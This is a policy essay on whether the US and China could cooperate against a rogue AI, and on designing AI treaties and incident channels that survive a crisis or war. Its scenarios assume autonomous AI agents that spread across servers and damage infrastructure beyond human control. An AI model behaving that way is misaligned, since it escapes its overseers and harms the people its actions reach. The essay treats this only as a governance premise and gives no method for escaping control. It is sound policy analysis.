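Some analysts expect fear of a shared catastrophe to bring rivals together. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that no responsible country wants to cause one and that self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation fails. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites new laws and risk frameworks in several countries as evidence that governments are already converging. Both articles describe peacetime politics, however, and a government that regulates a danger at home can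 still hope that it harms an enemy.

The opposing view starts from the rivals' aims. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States and China want different world orders and that AI is a means to the power to shape them. If so, either side could see an advantage in a rogue AI that did more damage to the other. The RAND players feared this, since they wanted China's help but also protection from Chinese opportunism in the same crisis.

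China's history shows that rivals can cooperate against a common enemy and still fight each other. The Nationalists and Communists stopped their civil war and formed an alliance against Japan in 1937. In January 1941, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army and killed thousands of its soldiers. The alliance formally lasted until Japan's defeat, and then the civil war resumed. A rogue AI whose origin the two sides dispute would be a far less clear common enemy than Japan was.

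Uneven losses could also delay cooperation until it was less useful. In the earlier model, a hostile government joins a common effort only if its own loss exceeds *k* times its rival's loss. Suppose the United States loses 10 points a week to the agents and China loses 4. At *k* = 0.5, China's net gain from stopping them is 4 − 5 = −1, so it waits. If the weekly losses later grow to 12 and 10, its net gain becomes 10 − 6 = 4 and it joins, but by then the agents are on many more servers.

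Uncertainty about where the agents would spread next could make both governments act sooner. Each might expect to lose about as much as the other, and even a very hostile government would then gain by stopping them. The agents' American origin could weaken this effect, because Beijing might suspect that American engineers secretly knew how to protect their own systems.

The truces suggest that two enemies would be more likely to take matching steps at home than to work together. Each would disconnect its own infected servers, tell the other when it was doing so, and keep its logs and military networks closed to the other side. This would leave gaps where agents could survive, but it would not require either government to stop the war or believe everything the other said.

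## Designing AI agreements to outlast a crisis

Two enemies could more easily take matching steps against a rogue AI if they had agreed on those steps before becoming enemies. Negotiators can limit how much of an agreement a crisis destroys by setting rules on how long it lasts, how a party can withdraw, and which provisions continue when others stop. States have long experience with such rules, but the main proposals for AI agreements do little to address war between members.

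### What states usually write into treaties

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including more than 80% of the economic agreements but only just over half of the environmental ones. The chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70% of the agreements let a party withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside some duties without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

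Among disarmament agreements, 63% give an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

Koremenos argues that these clauses help agreements last, because governments sign more readily when they can limit their losses. Notice periods and similar details stop governments from using the clauses opportunistically. Her 2005 article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that end dates are more common when the future is uncertain and governments are averse to risk, and both conditions apply to AI.

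Her data cover the clauses states write into agreements, but don't measure whether those agreements survive a war. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal and amendment clauses made no significant difference to whether international organisations survived. Both findings can be true if such clauses mainly make it easier for states to join.

### How easy it should be to leave

Suppose a government gains 2 points a year from an agreement for ten years, until conditions change and it starts losing 6 points a year. If it could never leave, the losses would cancel its 20-point gain in three years and four months. If it could leave with 12 months' notice, it would lose only 6 points, and with four months' notice only 2.

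A short notice period is worse for the partner because it leaves less time to respond. A country with 100,000 advanced chips could finish the 33-day training run in the earlier example about a month after its notice ran out, so four months' notice would give its partner about five months.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a cap on training compute that NATO members and China would join. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so members could respond if a non-member started building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied.

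| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | If a party is at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | It may suspend most duties until hostilities end |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | No provision |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | No provision |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | It cannot leave until the conflict ends |
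| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | No provision |

No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But the United States, Russia and China all belong to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until peace. Accepting this restriction is easier for rules that protect their own captured soldiers than for limits on a military technology.

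An agreement with an end date can expire when relations are too poor for the parties to replace it, as New START did. Finke's five-year term could lapse the same way, because members would have to agree on new conditions or an extension. An agreement that renews automatically unless a party objects, as CERN's agreements with Russia did, can continue while governments are not speaking.

### Suspending one part and keeping the rest

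The Washington Naval Treaty limited the fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Under article 22, a party at war could notify the others and suspend its duties until hostilities ended, but it still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships or seize warships that its shipyards were building for another country. The treaty ended in 1936, before its members fought each other, so no great-power war tested the clause.

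The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause, which Ukraine has used since Russia's full-scale invasion. It lets a government set aside some rights in wartime, but never the ban on torture.

Russia in 2023 and India in 2025 suspended treaties that had no clause for doing so, and both stopped exchanging data that would have reduced suspicion. An AI agreement could let a party pause inspections for six months at a time while requiring it to keep sending accident warnings. Leaders would then also have a part of the agreement they could publicly suspend. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences similarly suspended its seminars with Soviet scientists, but it soon began private meetings with them on nuclear weapons.

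Separate agreements offer similar protection. Suppose an arrangement has four parts, including accident warnings, and each has an 80% chance of surviving a crisis. If the failure of one part ends the others, the chance that the accident warnings survive falls to 0.8⁴, or 41%. If each part is a separate agreement, that chance stays at 80%. The 41% figure assumes that the parts would otherwise fail independently, which is unlikely when one crisis threatens them all.

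Tying the parts of an agreement together can also deter cheating, because a government that breaks one part loses the rest. That may be worth the risk for limits and inspections, but accident warnings are better kept separate, since neither country gains by losing them in a dispute over inspections.

### Who runs the agreement and who can see it

The dialogues with the United States that China cut in 2022 resumed only after the two presidents met. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking. Engineers could keep up that habit without waiting for summits if they had their own budget and a fixed meeting schedule.

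Automatic exchanges also make it harder for cooperation to lapse. India and Pakistan exchange their nuclear lists every 1 January, so stopping takes a deliberate decision. The AI dialogue has no such routine. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage includes a schedule beyond the November round.

A neutral body could hold sensitive records, such as the locations of data centres, and tell each government only whether the other had complied. This would partly address the objection that monitoring helps an enemy choose targets. Both sides would still have to trust the body's staff, and governments have a reason not to, because the United States spied through UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq.

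Confidentiality lets officials admit failures without embarrassment, but politicians and voters will not defend an arrangement they don't know about. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec to share atomic research. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the law, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have pursued it if he had known. The United States and China could publish the rules of their channel and the number of alerts each year while keeping the messages private.

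### How AI proposals treat war and withdrawal

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council.

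The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject threatened the state's supreme interests. During that year it would have to destroy its large chip clusters or put them under the council's control.

The draft has no terms for a war between members, and several of its rules would work badly in one. A council member that left because of a war with another member would have to put its chips under the control of a council that included its enemy. Challenge inspections need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one even in peacetime. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, so it could not act as a neutral holder of data.

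The draft would also permit "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Other members would agree not to treat justified actions as provocations. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway and that written rules make abuse less likely. But a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre to a missile would be unlikely to accept the attacker's explanation, so a strike under this clause could start a war that ended the treaty.

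Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could go further by installing switches that let either one permanently disable the other's chips. This would make the penalty for leaving the agreement much greater, but in a war each side would have a strong reason to use its switch first.

Finke does not deal with war between members either. The clause is there in case an outsider catches up, and Finke would leave it out if that were impossible.

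The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) rely on trade for enforcement. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that access to global markets should depend on meeting global safety standards, checked by an international audit. Their later Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds incident reporting and contingency plans. Losing market access is a serious penalty while the United States and China trade, but a war between them would stop most of that trade and remove the penalty when it was needed.

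The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 and now backed by more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It calls for a list of bans, checks that auditors can carry out, and an independent body to oversee them. It does not cover withdrawal or war. The organisers point out that states negotiated bans on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This is fair evidence that rivals can agree, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the ban.

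With about a month left before that deadline, the closest things Washington and Beijing have to red lines are their 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and their spoken understanding of November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions.

Current plans for an international body do not offer a neutral home for an agreement. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so Washington would be unlikely to trust it with American records. The UN has a wider membership, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part in the UN's 2026 dialogue only at working level. In consultations before the dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

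### The incident channel in four crises

Even without a crisis, the US-China incident channel could open with very little to transmit. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't require it either. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but several agencies share the work. The test below assumes that both governments fix this problem but change nothing else.

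| Event | What would probably fail first | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Large arms sale to Taiwan | The next round of talks, and the work of setting up the channel | A separate technical group with fixed dates |
| Chinese blockade of Taiwan | Quick replies | Notices that duty officers can send and answer themselves |
| Limited strike by either side | Willingness to reveal which systems are failing | A very short notice that stays in force while everything else pauses |
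| Open war | The physical line and the will to use it | A neutral relay and terms written for war |

After an arms sale, Beijing might postpone the AI dialogue, as it halted nuclear talks in 2024. The dialogue does not yet have public rules or staff, so a delay could stop it from ever starting. A technical group that was already exchanging test messages would be more likely to survive, though China has cancelled regular military meetings before.

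A blockade would probably also end the trade consultations that host the AI dialogue. Officials would be afraid to answer an alert without permission, and each side would suspect an intrusion was an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides AI incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks. Limiting the channel to accidents would let an officer acknowledge a message without discussing blame for the crisis.

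Suppose American missiles hit a Chinese base, or Chinese missiles hit an American one, and both governments paused to decide what to do next. If one side warned the other about a dangerous AI agent, listing which power grids were failing would help the enemy choose its next target. A warning that gave only the time, the agent's technical signature and a way to block it would reveal much less. Leaders could suspend the wider dialogue in protest and still keep the channel for these warnings open.

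In an open war, each side would be attacking the other's networks, including the equipment that carries messages between them. Both might also use AI agents as weapons, so the rules would have to be limited to agents that neither side controlled. A neutral state could relay messages, as Switzerland did for the United States and Japan during the Second World War. In August 1945 Japan sent its surrender offer through Switzerland and Sweden. But diplomatic relays took hours or days, and a spreading agent could do great damage in that time.

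The changes for the first two crises copy arrangements that have worked between rivals. The changes for the other two are much less certain because they depend on enemies following rules that nobody has tried for AI.

### What the critics say

Some scholars think a treaty's design matters little compared with the interests of the states that sign it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. India's suspension of the Indus treaty, despite its outside guarantors and a court, supports their argument. Koremenos replies that governments would not negotiate the details of treaties so carefully if those details made no difference, but officials may also negotiate carefully out of legal habit.

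An agreement's design has mattered most when both sides wanted contact but procedure got in the way. The AI talks of 2024 lapsed for 28 months, although neither government announced an end to them. In 1995, Norway's warning about a research rocket never reached the Russian radar crews. Better rules might have prevented both failures, but they probably would not have persuaded Russia to admit American inspectors while Ukraine was attacking its bases.

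Other critics fear that an agreement built to survive war could tempt states to risk one. China's seat-belt argument against naval hotlines reflects the same concern. The political scientist Glenn Snyder similarly argued in the 1960s that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller conflicts seem safer. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a year after their 1998 nuclear tests.

A channel that reduces the risk of an AI disaster during a war could also make war more tempting, especially if AI accounts for much of the war's expected harm. Suppose a government expects a war to cause 50 points of harm, plus a 5% chance of an AI disaster that would cause another 100. A channel that halved this chance would lower the expected harm from 55 to 52.5, which is unlikely to change the government's decision. If the disaster would cause 2,000 points of harm, the expected harm would fall from 150 to 100, and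 the temptation would become a serious objection to the channel. But refusing to build the channel to keep war frightening would also leave both countries without it in a war that started by accident.
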